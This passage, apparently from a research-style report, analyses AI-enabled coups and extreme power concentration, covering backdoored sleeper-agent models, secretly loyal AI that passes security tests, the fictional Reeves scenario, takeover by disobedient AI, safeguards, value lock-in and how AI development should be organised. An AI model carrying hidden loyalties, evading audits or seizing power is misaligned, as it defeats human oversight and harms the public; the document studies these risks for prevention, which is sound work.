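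In 2024 a team led by Anthropic showed that a simple version is possible. It trained models to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert flaws when told it was 2024. Ordinary safety training did not remove the behaviour. The researchers knew what to look for because they had put it there themselves, but an auditor who suspected a hidden loyalty would have to search without knowing what triggered it. The audit would be harder still if the company's AI was much better than the auditor's.

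**Exclusive access to the strongest AI.** A few people could keep the most capable systems for themselves, perhaps by saying that wider access would be a security risk. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar estimate that by 2030 an AI company could afford to run one to ten billion copies of a human-level system, if the software used computing power as efficiently as a human brain does. Each copy could work nonstop, about five times as many hours as a person, so together they would equal 5 to 50 billion workers, compared with about 3.5 billion in the world today. The efficiency assumption is a big one, but even if the estimate were a thousand times too high, one executive would still have millions of expert advisers.

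*AI-enabled coups*, a shorter online version of the report, includes a story that combines all three. In 2030 a scientist called Nathan Reeves runs the American government's only advanced AI project. He gradually replaces his researchers with AI that answers to him alone. He begins to fear that the Pentagon will misuse his work. His AI adviser, which nobody else can consult, suggests making every later system secretly loyal to him. Security tests don't detect this loyalty, and the army buys drones and tanks that run on these systems. When the president tries to escalate a conflict abroad, Reeves has robots surround the White House and declares himself head of state.

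Reeves starts out wanting to keep a dangerous technology away from people he distrusts, much as OpenAI's founders did. His motives in the story are convincing, but the people around him are less believable, because the government has to give one man broad authority over its most important project and then buy all its weapons from him.

### Coups with a date and coups without one

Most people picture such a takeover as a military coup. If robots were loyal to the plotter, he could be a general, a head of state or the head of the company that supplied them. He might not need to control the whole army. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar point out that a few battalions have sometimes been enough when the plotters could keep other units from intervening. A group with exclusive access to advanced AI might also take control of machines the army already had, or develop new weapons without human engineers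 who could warn others.

In an executive coup, or self-coup, someone who already holds office weakens the legislature and the courts until they can no longer remove him. AI could help him find gaps in the constitution, write propaganda and identify opponents. Loyal AI officials would carry out instructions that human officials might leak or delay. In AXRP's podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson says it is hard to tell when such a coup has happened, and people might agree only near the end that the president had taken over.

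Gradually replacing officials with obedient software would make an executive coup harder to resist. Yoon announced martial law on television, so members of the National Assembly knew they had to get to the chamber that night. If he had instead spent three years replacing officials with software, it might never have been obvious when to act.

### The estimate of 23%

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), published in Forethought's newsletter, is one of the few attempts to quantify the danger. It estimates a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI reliably does what the people controlling it intend.

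Without those assumptions the number is smaller. Someone who thought superintelligence had an 80% chance of arriving this century, and a 50% chance of being obedient if it did, would get 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.23, or about 9%. This leaves out coups attempted with disobedient AI, which Forethought thinks might succeed for a while, until the AI took power.

The limit of 25 people is somewhat arbitrary, since most people would hardly notice whether 24 or 30 people ruled them. China's Politburo had 24 members when Xi Jinping began his third term as party leader, so permanent rule by a body of that size would count, but permanent rule by a committee of 30 would not.

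More than half of the 23% involves a head of government. In one of the two largest routes, an autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI. Its ruler would already have an obedient party and police force, so he would not need a coup. His main difficulties would be overcoming the American lead and then dealing with other countries' nuclear weapons.

The other main route is for the head of a democratic government to team up with a leading AI company. The company would supply the ability to train AI models, and the president would supply command of the armed forces and the power to tell regulators not to intervene. They would have to get past courts, legislators, rival companies and the company's own staff, any of whom might object while it was still possible to stop them.

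Routes that involve only a company's leader add up to about 8%, or roughly a third of the total. nonplus thinks they are less likely mainly because the government of the company's own country could notice the company's growing power and step in. This is plausible, since the Pentagon gave Anthropic three days to accept its terms in February 2026, and a government that believed a company was planning a coup could act faster. But the argument is weaker for hidden loyalties, because a government cannot stop a plot it has not detected. It also relies on the head of government to protect everyone from the company, even though heads of government account for most of the risk.

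The numbers are mostly judgement. They combine gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are also gut estimates, and nonplus gives wide ranges for them. Such a model can keep guesses consistent with one another, but it adds no evidence. Small changes in the guesses can also change the result a lot. Suppose a plot has to clear four obstacles, with the same chance of success at each. Few people could honestly claim to know whether that chance was 50% or 65%, but the plot would succeed about 6% of the time in the first case and about 18% in the second.

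No country has had an AI-enabled coup, so nobody can check the estimate against past cases. It is more useful for comparing routes to a coup than for deciding how worried to be. Someone who put the total risk at 5% could still agree that a president backed by an AI company is more dangerous than a company acting alone.

### Slow armies and competing companies

Armed forces usually take a long time to adopt new equipment. Lockheed Martin won the contract to develop the F-35 fighter in 2001, and the Pentagon approved full-rate production in 2024. Building enough robots to control a large country would take years even if the technology were ready, and legislators would have to approve the funding.

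Forethought replies that rivalry between countries could make armies hurry to automate, as wars have made them hurry before. Robots might also become cheap. Davidson and his co-authors cite a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run and that mass production could bring this below $1. Since a coup might need only a few battalions, the danger could begin long before the army was fully automated.

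Even if armies were slow to adopt AI, that would not delay an executive coup. A government could install software that writes decrees or reads citizens' messages in months, because it needs no new factories or vehicles.

Competition between AI companies is a more promising check. If several companies had systems of similar ability, a plotter using one would face opponents with the others. Economic power is also still widely spread. According to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, no company earns as much as 1% of the world's income.

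Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar agree that the risk would be much higher if one project were far ahead. They doubt competition would last, because the first company to automate its research might pull away from the others. Competition also does little to stop a head of state who can give orders to all the companies, or who needs only one willing supplier. For example, when Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours.

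### Whether anyone would notice, and what they could do

A plot involves many suspicious acts, and people tend to tell others what they have seen. Engineers might notice something odd in a model's training, and civil servants might ask why the president needed a list of judges. AI could help these people. *The Disruptive Politics of AI* (2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, accepts that AI has become a crucial tool of repression, but argues that it also helps activists organise and makes corruption harder for autocrats to hide.

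This is a real advantage while citizens can use AI nearly as good as the government's and the government has something to fear from them. But AI could replace the engineers and civil servants who might notice a plot. Those who notice must also be able to obstruct it. The soldiers in Seoul could see what Yoon was doing, and this mattered because he could not continue without them.

The political scientist Naunihal Singh argued in his 2014 book *Seizing Power* that the outcome of a military coup depends on coordination among officers. Most officers want to avoid fighting one another, so each tries to join the side he expects the others to join. Plotters seize broadcasting stations to convince everyone that they have already won. In April 1961, four retired French generals took control of Algiers to stop President Charles de Gaulle from giving up Algeria. De Gaulle appealed to the troops in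 a broadcast, which conscripts heard on their transistor radios. Many refused to follow the generals, and the coup collapsed within days.

A plotter with loyal robots would not have this problem, because the robots would not be guessing which side would win. His human opponents would still have to guess, while deciding whether to oppose machines that could not be scared into backing down. Until the army was mostly automated, though, he would also need to win over human officers, and a failed attempt during that time might frighten the country into adopting better safeguards.

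The same lack of hesitation could work against him. Conscripts may be afraid to be the first to refuse an illegal order, but if every robot had been trained to put the law above its commander, they would all refuse together.

### Safeguards, and who could remove them

Most of Forethought's safeguards are meant to give AI systems, or the people around them, some of the power to refuse that soldiers and officials have now. Developers would train AI to obey the law and to refuse to help anyone insert a hidden loyalty. Independent teams would test whether this training had worked, and auditors would examine the models, their training data and the training code. Security would have to keep out a company's own senior executives as well as foreign spies, because executives are best placed to create a hidden loyalty.

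Developers would also share their strongest systems with several independent groups, so that no small circle had exclusive access. Governments would buy military AI from more than one supplier, so that a hidden loyalty in one company's drones would not affect other companies' drones, provided the suppliers had not all built on the same model. No single person would command enough military AI to stage a coup, and government AI would not serve a political party's interests.

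One reader of *AI-enabled coups* worried that hackers might impersonate a trusted official or secretly change a model's training. Another asked why companies should ever make a version of a model that follows every instruction, even for their own use. One author thought companies could plausibly do without one by training a less restricted version when a particular test required it and deleting it afterwards.

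The people most able to stage a coup are often in charge of the safeguards against one. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar concede that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards, but argue that he could not remove all of them alone, since some would depend on the legislature or on limits built into the technology. Removing the others would take time and might alert people. A leader might also never think seriously about seizing power unless he saw an easy opportunity.

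They add that even powerful people should want these protections, because none of them can be sure of winning. This is more persuasive to a senator or the head of the third-largest AI company than to a sitting president, who has a much better idea of who would win. Another reader suggested that leaders who believed in the danger might put their allies in charge of the AI companies, which would make a coup by their opponents less likely but would also make it easier for the leaders to carry out one themselves.

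Another objection is that preventing a coup might make a takeover by AI itself more likely, which could be worse. If a coup ended the race to build more powerful AI, it might prevent an AI takeover. Suppose that rule by a small group would destroy 10% of the value of the future and an AI takeover would destroy all of it. One reader pointed out that a coup would then be the lesser evil whenever the chance of an AI takeover without it was above 10%.

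The reply was that a coup would seldom prevent an AI takeover. The plotter would have to give AI enormous power while most of the people who could supervise it opposed him. A disobedient AI would then have an ideal opportunity to take over, and if the AI was obedient enough to hand the power back, an AI takeover was probably unlikely anyway. The reader was not fully persuaded, because a disobedient AI might find a human ruler useful for a while and leave him in place, letting him believe he was in charge.

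Some safeguards avoid this dilemma. An auditor who searches a model for a secret loyalty to its maker might also find that it has developed aims of its own, and protecting the training process from executives also makes it harder for anyone else to tamper with it. Other measures need more care, such as giving more groups access to the strongest AI, which makes a coup harder but also gives more people the chance to lose control of it.

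## How an unchecked ruler with obedient AI would govern, and for how long

If someone used obedient AI to take over a state and then the rest of the world, nobody could vote him out, and he would need nobody's labour or loyalty. It would hardly matter who took this position first if almost anyone in it would govern kindly, or if almost anyone would govern cruelly. In the second case, the only sensible aim would be to stop anyone from taking it. People who have thought about this disagree about which case is closer to the truth and about how long such a ruler could last.

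### Two predictions

In Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), Tom Davidson leans towards thinking that a person who took over the world using AI would be worse than an AI that took over by itself. Evolution favoured people who were selfish when they could get away with it, and people keep learning during their lives that selfishness can benefit them. Developers train AI on plenty of malicious text, but they then reward it for being helpful and honest, and they can watch it far more closely than society can watch a person.

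Most people and most AI systems would never seize power, so Davidson compares the ones that would. A person who took over the world would probably score high on what psychologists call the dark triad: narcissism, manipulativeness and a lack of empathy. He might also enjoy cruelty or want revenge. An AI that took over would be worse than average too, because its training must have gone wrong. But the training might have given it fairly decent aims and failed only in getting it to accept human control.

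Davidson isn't sure of this. Future AI may learn mostly from automated tasks such as writing software, where it is rewarded for finishing the job but not for kindness, and it might then use the future for things of no value to anyone. A commenter on *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* on the forum LessWrong recalls that several people there had already considered the question and concluded that human takeover was probably better on average. Davidson also concedes that a ruler who already had everything would have less reason to hurt people.

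Seth Herd's *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* (ASI is artificial superintelligence) builds on that last thought. Herd assumes that most people wish others more good than harm, and argues that most cruelty in history had a practical purpose, usually wealth or safety. Past rulers were afraid, because a deposed king could expect to die, perhaps along with his family, and badly informed, because their advisers flattered them. Herd argues that a ruler with a loyal superintelligence would have none of these problems. If he cared about other people even slightly, he could tell the AI to improve their lives, and he would have centuries to listen to criticism and become a better ruler. Herd sums this up as "secure power probably purifies". He gives a 90–99% chance of good or very good results and a 1–10% chance of very bad ones.

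Davidson and Herd could both be right, because Davidson is comparing an unchecked ruler with an AI takeover, while Herd is comparing one with a world in which many people own AI that can invent new weapons. Herd would prefer that nobody build such AI until people understand it better. The two do disagree about what sort of person would end up in charge and how power would change that person.

### Who gets there

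Herd also debated the dangers of such a ruler with a LessWrong user called cousin_it. In the comments, Herd guesses that fewer than 1% of people are sadistic towards most others, but he accepts that such people are overrepresented among the powerful.

Suppose 1% of people are dangerously cruel. If a cruel person is ten times as likely as anyone else to take over the world, the chance that the ruler is cruel is about 9%. If a cruel person is thirty times as likely, the chance is about 23%. Nobody knows the right multiplier, but Herd's upper limit of 10% is hard to defend if Davidson is even roughly right about who seizes power.

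The route to power should affect the multiplier. Someone who stages a coup has shown a willingness to seize power, while an elected president who happens to be in office when the technology arrives has not. Herd points out that people often gain power because others find them trustworthy and cooperative. This would apply less to a plotter who could rely on obedient AI instead of human accomplices, since he would have less need to seem trustworthy.

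### What experiments have found

Psychologists have tried to test whether power changes people. In 2006 Adam Galinsky and his colleagues asked 57 students to write about a time when they had power over someone, or when someone had power over them. The students then drew a capital E on their own foreheads. Of those who had recalled having power, 33% drew it so that it looked backwards to everyone else, compared with 12% of the others. The researchers concluded that power makes people worse at seeing things from another point of view. But in 2016 a project called Many Labs 3 repeated another experiment from the same paper at about 20 sites and found almost no effect.

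Experiments with real money are more convincing. In 2015 Samuel Bendahan and colleagues let some volunteers decide how to pay themselves and their followers. Some choices raised the leader's pay but reduced the group's total. Leaders made more of these choices when they had more followers or more options. In a second experiment, with 240 people, those who scored high on honesty behaved better at first, but over time power affected them too.

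Research on wealth points the other way. *Social class and prosociality* (2025), a review led by Junhui Wu, combined 471 studies of whether richer and better-educated people are more or less helpful to others. According to the Chinese Academy of Sciences (2025), the studies covered 2.34 million people, and those from higher social classes were slightly more helpful. One explanation is that they can afford to be, which is close to Herd's view. However, The Jerusalem Post reports that the link was stronger when others could see the generous act. A ruler who answered to nobody would have less to gain from looking generous.

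None of these people had anything like the security Herd describes. A volunteer with three followers and a few dollars to divide goes home afterward to live among equals. The experiments give some reason to doubt that power improves people, but they can't show what a century of absolute power would do to someone.

### Rulers who had little to fear

History is more relevant, and Herd's main example is the treatment of Russian serfs. He argues that nobles mostly exploited serfs for money, and that some of the worst abuses happened when a noble was close to ruin. He admits that everything he knows about the period comes from asking AI models, so the example is weak evidence of how a world ruler would behave.

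In the debate, cousin_it brings up King Leopold II, who was good to Belgians and horrible to the Congolese. He had to deal with a parliament in Belgium, but the Congo was his personal property, and for more than twenty years nobody there could stop him. Herd answers that Leopold wanted rubber, and a ruler with robots could collect it without forcing anyone to work. cousin_it replies that the early United States didn't need Native Americans' labour either, but this didn't help them, because the country wanted their land. Even an extremely rich ruler might want particular places on Earth where other people already live.

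Herd's claim that past cruelty was practical fits Leopold much better than it fits Stalin or Mao. The economist Bryan Caplan (2008) estimates in *The totalitarian threat* that totalitarian governments killed more than 100 million civilians. He argues that they needed only a small fraction of this brutality to stay in power, and used most of it to turn ordinary, self-interested people into willing servants of the state. After Stalin's death, his successors kept the Soviet Union obedient by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year. If Caplan is right, even a secure and wealthy ruler could treat people brutally to change what they believed.

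Herd could answer that Stalin never felt secure, whatever his position. Some rulers have also become milder once their rivals were gone. Octavian put hundreds of Roman opponents on death lists in 43 BC, but as the emperor Augustus he pardoned many of his enemies and governed fairly moderately for four decades. People would need to know in advance whether a new ruler would act like Augustus or like Stalin, and few Romans in 43 BC would have predicted Octavian's later moderation.

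A reader of Herd's essay thought its approach excused too much. The reader argued that most people have chances to steal from someone weaker and don't take them, so a person who hurts others whenever there is something to gain is what we normally mean by a bad person. Herd replied that his argument concerns a world where people no longer gain from hurting others. That is a fair reply about money, but it is less convincing about sex, revenge or the pleasure of being obeyed, because robots cannot remove those motives.

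### Whether generosity would be almost free

The world economy now produces about $14,000 a year for each person. If AI made it a thousand times larger and the ruler kept 99%, the remaining 1% would still give everyone about $140,000 a year, ten times today's average. Herd therefore thinks a ruler would need very little goodwill to make his subjects rich.

Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, describes a darker possibility that he considers unlikely but serious. Once the elite no longer needed workers and soldiers, it would have no incentive to support a guaranteed income for everyone else and, as Drexler also feared, might see no reason for other people to exist. Carvalho is right that the incentive would disappear, but people can give without one, and most give something to strangers. But in the debate, cousin_it points out that rich countries could already prevent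 much of their homelessness cheaply and haven't.

Even a generous ruler might not want to spend his 1% on the people already alive. He could create creatures he liked better, as cousin_it suggests, or decide that he needed the whole economy for his own project. He could give his subjects food and medicine for almost nothing, but they would also want to be able to criticise him or choose another ruler, and allowing that would reduce his power.

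Herd expects the ruler to learn from criticism, with a superintelligence to tell him whether his critics have a point. If he wanted flattery, he would have to ask for it and would remember having asked. But Herd acknowledges in a footnote that people tend to avoid those who raise uncomfortable questions, and that this will lead them to tell the AI to be sycophantic. One commenter on the debate imagined the ruler as a three-year-old who got everything he wished for and faced difficulties only when he asked for them. Such a child probably wouldn't grow into the best version of himself, and an adult in his position might not do much better.

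The same commenter objected to Herd's prediction that most people, given enough time, would settle on something like libertarian utilitarianism, a philosophy that values everyone's freedom and happiness. Herd may end up there, but a devout Christian might be just as sure that any ruler with eternity to think would come to God.

Herd argues persuasively that a secure ruler would have fewer reasons to be cruel than past tyrants had, and that he could make people comfortable while giving up little himself. Herd gives much weaker reasons to expect the ruler to be wise or to leave people free. His range of 90–99% seems far too confident for a situation nobody has been in, and Herd himself says all of this is too uncertain to bet the future on.

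### Why the worst regimes ended

A bad ruler would do much less damage if he could not stay in power for long, and the most extreme dictatorships of the twentieth century were mostly short-lived. Hitler's lasted twelve years. Caplan thinks this was largely luck. He distinguishes totalitarian governments, which try to remake human nature, from ordinary authoritarian ones, which seek obedience and have often survived for a long time.

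Hitler faced no serious opposition at home and lost power only because foreign armies destroyed his. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died. Their successors then relaxed the system because they were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth to the old policies. Nikita Khrushchev released most of the Soviet Union's slave labourers, and Deng did much the same for Chinese peasants after Mao. Caplan points out that communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people, and the reforms began when conditions were comparatively good, so communism's failures don't explain the change.

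They had lost faith partly because senior officials travelled and saw that people in freer societies were richer and happier. A regime could prevent this by cutting itself off, as North Korea has, but then it would stop learning from foreigners and fall behind them, until its neighbours could overthrow it at little risk to themselves. In Caplan's account, totalitarian rulers therefore have to choose between exposing their future leaders to dangerous ideas and becoming weak.

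A totalitarian world government could let its economy and science stagnate, since no rival would overtake it, and its officials would never see a better way of living. Caplan thinks a few totalitarian states that divided up the world, as in George Orwell's *1984*, would also be more stable than the regimes of the past.

Caplan doesn't think better surveillance would make much difference. Stalin's police could already deal with ordinary dissidents, and the people who eventually ended the Soviet system were secret doubters inside the party, such as Mikhail Gorbachev. Caplan worries more about brain scans or genetic tests that could identify future Gorbachevs, and about drugs that make people docile. Obedient AI would solve the ruler's problem more simply, because a ruler who governed through software would not need to promote human officials who might have doubts.

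### Caplan's 5%

Caplan estimates a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will appear within the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. He lowers this to 0.1% if the number of independent countries never falls, and raises it to 25% if that number falls to one. These figures imply that he gives a single world state at most a 20% chance of appearing, because 20% of 25% is already the full 5%.

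Caplan admits that his numbers are guesses, and says he gives them so that people can see exactly where they disagree. They are based on the danger he expected, which was a world government that began democratically, through gradual mergers like the European Union, and went bad later. Nick Bostrom had suggested in his paper on singletons that a country might instead use a breakthrough in AI or nanotechnology to subjugate the others. Caplan thought this highly implausible, because modern communications would not let anyone monopolise a breakthrough for long enough. Anyone who takes an AI takeover seriously should therefore add that risk to his 5%.

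Caplan also warned on the blog Econlib (2008) that people who want a world government to handle global catastrophes could easily be preparing the way for a worse catastrophe.

### If the ruler did not die

Stalin reportedly had scientists working on ways to extend his life. According to the 80,000 Hours podcast, Caplan thinks there is an 80% chance that Stalin would still be ruling Russia today if they had succeeded. The researcher Anders Sandberg disagrees. A comment on *Forever Leaders*, an online essay about ageless politicians, cites data suggesting that dictators who never aged would rule only about four years longer on average, because most lose power for reasons other than aging.

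Both could be right, since Stalin was much harder to remove than an average dictator. The four-year figure also comes from a world in which generals and ministers can turn against their leader. Obedient AI might prevent coups and revolts, which would leave old age as one of the few things that could end a dictator's rule. Jacob Nyrup of the University of Oslo finds that the average age of dictators has risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, while that of democratic leaders has stayed at about 55. In September 2025 an open microphone in Beijing picked up Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping talking about organ transplants and the possibility of living to 150.

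### How AI could keep a regime the same

In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden and colleagues go further than Caplan and explain how a regime could keep the same values for millions of years, whether or not its founder was still alive. They assume AI that can do anything a person can, at least as well and as cheaply, but it need not be superintelligent.

The regime would first have to record exactly what its founder wanted. Written laws do this poorly, because nobody can ask a dead lawmaker how his law applies to something he never imagined. Suppose a ruler wants everyone to honour his religion for ever, and a thousand years later people on Mars ask which way to face when they pray. To settle such questions, he could leave behind an AI that had questioned him about thousands of cases and could answer as he would have. If scientists learned to copy a human brain into a computer, he could leave a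 copy of himself.

Computer files can become corrupted, so the regime would keep several copies and compare them. If a given bit has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong in each copy, the chance that it is wrong in most of three copies is about 3 in a million. With five copies, the chance is about 1 in 100 million. The regime would store the copies in different places, so that only a worldwide disaster or a deliberate attack could destroy them all.

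Preserving the file is easy, but the AI systems that run the government have to keep learning, and their goals might gradually change. Finnveden and colleagues suggest resetting them often to a version that the regime has already tested. For an important decision, the regime could start fresh copies of the original AI, give each the facts in a different order, and see whether they agreed. If they didn't, it could choose something safe and avoid the question in future. A very cautious regime could even forbid philosophy, so that nobody devised an argument that might change an AI's mind.

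Obedient AI systems would never die and could do every job the regime depended on, so a strike or mutiny would not hurt it. They could also watch everyone the regime ruled. In 2022, renting computer chips with roughly the processing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour. At that price, watching one person day and night would have cost almost $88,000 a year, which no government could afford for a whole population. If the price fell a hundredfold, the yearly cost per person would be under $900. The regime might not need to watch people so closely if it could stop them from building terrible weapons, creating a rival power or leaving for another planet without permission.

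Such a regime would also have to start with no serious rivals. The remaining threats would then be natural disasters and aliens. Finnveden and colleagues cite an estimate that natural disasters have about a 1 in 10,000 chance per century of destroying humanity or permanently wrecking civilisation. At that rate, people would last about a million years on average before such a disaster. AI that did not need crops or sunlight could survive most of them.

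### Ways it could fail

Finnveden and colleagues argue that lock-in may be possible, but they don't claim that it is likely. They are confident about storing information and resisting attack, but less confident about building AI with the right goals and keeping those goals stable. Holden Karnofsky, who had relied on the idea of lock-in in his writing, described his treatment of it as "pretty hand-wavy" in the Cold Takes post *Weak point in "most important century"*. He had linked to informal notes by Jess Riedel, who later helped write the fuller argument with Finnveden.

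*Stable totalitarianism*, an overview for people choosing careers, objects that a regime would have to take two unlikely steps, dominating much of the world and then making its dominance permanent. That is a good reason to doubt that an ordinary dictator could succeed. With AI the two steps are less separate, because a ruler with enough obedient AI to conquer his rivals could use the same AI to guard against new ones.

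Governments that last usually do so by adapting. The Chinese Communist Party went from running communes to allowing billionaires without giving up power, and it might have fallen if it had refused to change. But it had to adapt because it had foreign competitors and needed its people to work. A world government with obedient AI to do its work would face neither pressure, so it could survive without adapting.

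Factions are a more serious problem for a regime with several rulers, who might each want their own AI to have the final word. Copies of one ruler's brain could also quarrel, since each copy would care about its own comfort and survival. Finnveden and colleagues prefer specially designed AI to brain copies, with a central authority to decide what the founder's wishes mean. That authority would be the obvious target for anyone who wanted to change the regime from within.

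A founder may also find it hard to specify what the AI should preserve. They might order it to protect democracy forever, with one vote for each person. That rule would fail once people could copy their minds into computers, because whoever could afford the most copies would win every election. Unclear goals like this would not necessarily prevent lock-in, since the AI might faithfully enforce a mistaken rule that nobody had the power to correct.

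Finally, the ruler might change his mind. Herd thinks a secure ruler would rarely bind himself to a fixed plan, because he would be giving up his freedom. This is plausible, and Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that almost nobody may want to build an institution they could never alter. But if only the ruler can change the regime, everyone else is stuck with whatever he decides. He might become kinder, or he might make the regime worse after a thousand good years. He could also lose his freedom gradually, by securing his government for a few decades, then for a few centuries, until even he could not easily undo it.

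### If the government meant well

In 1952 Britain had an elected government, independent courts and a new health service that was free to everyone. That year a court convicted the mathematician Alan Turing of "gross indecency" for having sex with a man, and he agreed to hormone injections to avoid prison. Many decent people thought the law was right. If that government had been able to make its values permanent, gay men in Britain might still be going to prison.

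Even a well-meaning government with mostly good values would do harm by locking them in, because people would lose the chance to discover which ones were wrong. Yudkowsky had the same worry in 2004 about programmers who wrote their own morality into a superintelligence.

Some permanence could still be worth having. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that people might want to guarantee certain human rights or ban weapons that could end civilisation, and that some stability may be needed to stop someone worse from locking in his own values later. They prefer institutions that can change only through a few processes people have approved in advance, such as voting or moral reflection. This is a much better aim than preserving a list of policies, but someone would still have to decide who can vote and what counts as reflection.

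The men who wrote the American constitution tried a small version of this. They let later generations amend nearly all of it, but to keep the southern states in the union they ruled out any amendment before 1808 that would let Congress ban the import of slaves. Because this restriction had an end date, Congress was able to ban these imports from 1 January 1808, the first day the constitution allowed it.

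## Who should build the most powerful AI: one project, several companies or an international body

Nobody has yet built AI that could make a government permanent, so people can still decide who builds it and on what terms. Proposals range from a single American project to an agreement not to build it for now. Most of their proponents worry mainly that China will win the race to build it or that nobody will be able to control it. Their remedies often put the technology in fewer hands, which makes it easier for one person to take it over.

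### One national project

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published a series of essays predicting that the American government would take charge of building superintelligence within a few years, and arguing that it should. He did not trust start-ups to keep the technology from Chinese spies, or their chief executives to command something more powerful than nuclear weapons. That November the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a programme like the Manhattan Project "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI.

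Aschenbrenner also made the safety argument that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver" (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). A country a year ahead could spend six months making its AI safe and still finish first. It could then negotiate international safety rules from a position of strength.

Rendall and colleagues reply that an American monopoly could empower a dictator inside the United States, and that China might start a war before the Americans finished. They also doubt that the Trump administration would use its lead to work on safety. According to a *New York Times* headline they cite from September 2026, Trump said a smart president was all that was needed to rein in AI. A national project would rely almost entirely on the president's judgment.

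Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) gives a best guess that one project would be worse than several, but describes this as very uncertain. Its firmest advice is that nobody should be confident that centralising would be good.

If the United States pooled all its chips in one project, it could move faster and gain a larger lead in the race with China, which would let it slow down later. But the Chinese government might respond by pooling its own chips, trying harder to steal American models, or blockading Taiwan, where factories make many of the world's most advanced chips. A project that politicians had presented to voters as a way to beat China would also be hard to pause when a pause mattered most.

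Security is a better argument for a single project, which would have fewer systems to defend and could use the government's best protection. But it would also attract more serious attacks, and the government could protect several companies if it wanted to.

The effect on power is clearer, because a single project would not face two pressures that rival companies do. Rivals have the expertise to notice a secret loyalty in a competitor's model and a reason to expose it. They also have to sell their best models to the public to keep up. A single project would also work more closely with the White House than any of several companies would, because the president's attention would not be divided among them.

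The government could impose checks on such a project, such as letting many companies adapt and sell its models, or forbidding it to lobby politicians or buy advertisements. Forethought points out that a government can reverse these policies, whereas a company in a competitive market has to sell its product to survive. It has not seen a convincing explanation of what would stop the project from ignoring its rules once it had enormous power.

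Someone who shares Aschenbrenner's view could answer that the American chain of command has kept nuclear weapons under civilian control for eighty years. That is an achievement, but a president might be able to use superintelligence to govern without Congress, which was never possible with nuclear weapons.

### Several companies under public law

The main alternative is to leave AI with competing companies and regulate them more strictly. In June 2026 Amodei proposed treating the most advanced models rather like new airliners. Outside experts would test each one for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a model only for failing one of these tests. The testers could be a public agency or private organisations that the government licensed and inspected.

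This would give the public a check that it lacks under the voluntary promises of September 2026. But a model secretly loyal to its maker's chief executive could pass all four tests, unless the testers counted that loyalty as a loss of control. The power to block models could also be abused. An administration that had just tried to punish Anthropic for its politics might have blocked the company's next model by declaring it unsafe. Amodei wants the law to protect against political favouritism, and courts would have to enforce that protection much faster than they acted in Anthropic's case.

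Amodei went further that November, proposing five principles for AI laws that Mowshowitz (2026) lists in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. One is that outside evaluators should work inside the companies with the same access as employees. This could help a great deal against secret loyalties, because someone who watches a model's training is more likely to notice one than someone who sees only the finished product. American regulators have long kept examiners inside the largest banks in a similar way, though critics have accused some examiners of growing too friendly with the bankers.

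Competition also makes companies hurry. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote in September that companies had to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could catch up. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes executives asking governments and rivals to impose restraint because they did not think they could safely slow down alone. Jacob Coxon, a researcher leaving Anthropic over the race, wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Anthropic's head of alignment science posted in support of him.

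Rivalry can also improve safety. Companies have a reason to look for faults in one another's models, and customers may prefer the safer product, though they usually can't tell which it is. But a company that delays a model for extra tests loses sales immediately.

Dave Karpf thinks the people who run AI companies should not set the pace. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives make the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slowdown. A slowdown usually benefits the company in the lead. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) had predicted in June that people would accuse Anthropic of using strict rules to lock in its dominance.

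The accusation is fair, but a rule can help Anthropic and still be good. Amodei's tests would apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, so most small firms would be exempt. But the tests would burden a company trying to catch up with the leaders, and if there were fewer serious competitors, fewer people would be able to expose a plot.

Competition also may not spread the benefits of AI as widely as its defenders hope. *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026) compares AI to electricity arriving in a rural American town in the 1920s. Private power companies thought most farms were not worth connecting, and by the mid-1930s only about one American farm in ten had electricity. Most farms got it after the federal government began lending to farmer-owned cooperatives. Citizens may need AI nearly as good as their government's to protect themselves,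 but a market might supply it only to those who can pay.

### Fewer projects or more

Having fewer projects reduces the danger of losing control of an AI but increases the danger of someone using AI to seize power. One careless project could lose control of its AI and endanger everyone, however careful the others were. But if there were five projects, a person who took over one would still have to overcome the other four.

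A simple model shows the conflict. Suppose each project has a 5% chance of losing control of its AI and a 20% chance of being captured by someone who wants to seize power. A single loss of control is enough to cause a disaster, but a power grab succeeds only if more than half of the projects are captured. If these events are independent, the chance that at least one of n projects loses control is 1 − 0.95ⁿ. The other figures are calculated in the same way.

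| Number of projects | Loss of control | Seizure of power | Either disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 20.0% | 24.0% |
| 3 | 14.3% | 10.4% | 23.2% |
| 5 | 22.6% | 5.8% | 27.1% |

The numbers are invented, and slightly different ones would change which row looked best. Racing could also raise the 5% as the number of projects grew. The assumption that the events are independent matters at least as much. If every company trains its models in the same way, they may all have the same flaw, and five projects might then be hardly more dangerous than one. And if a president can give orders to every company, five projects might be no safer from him than one. Having several companies therefore protects people much better from an ambitious chief executive than from an ambitious president.

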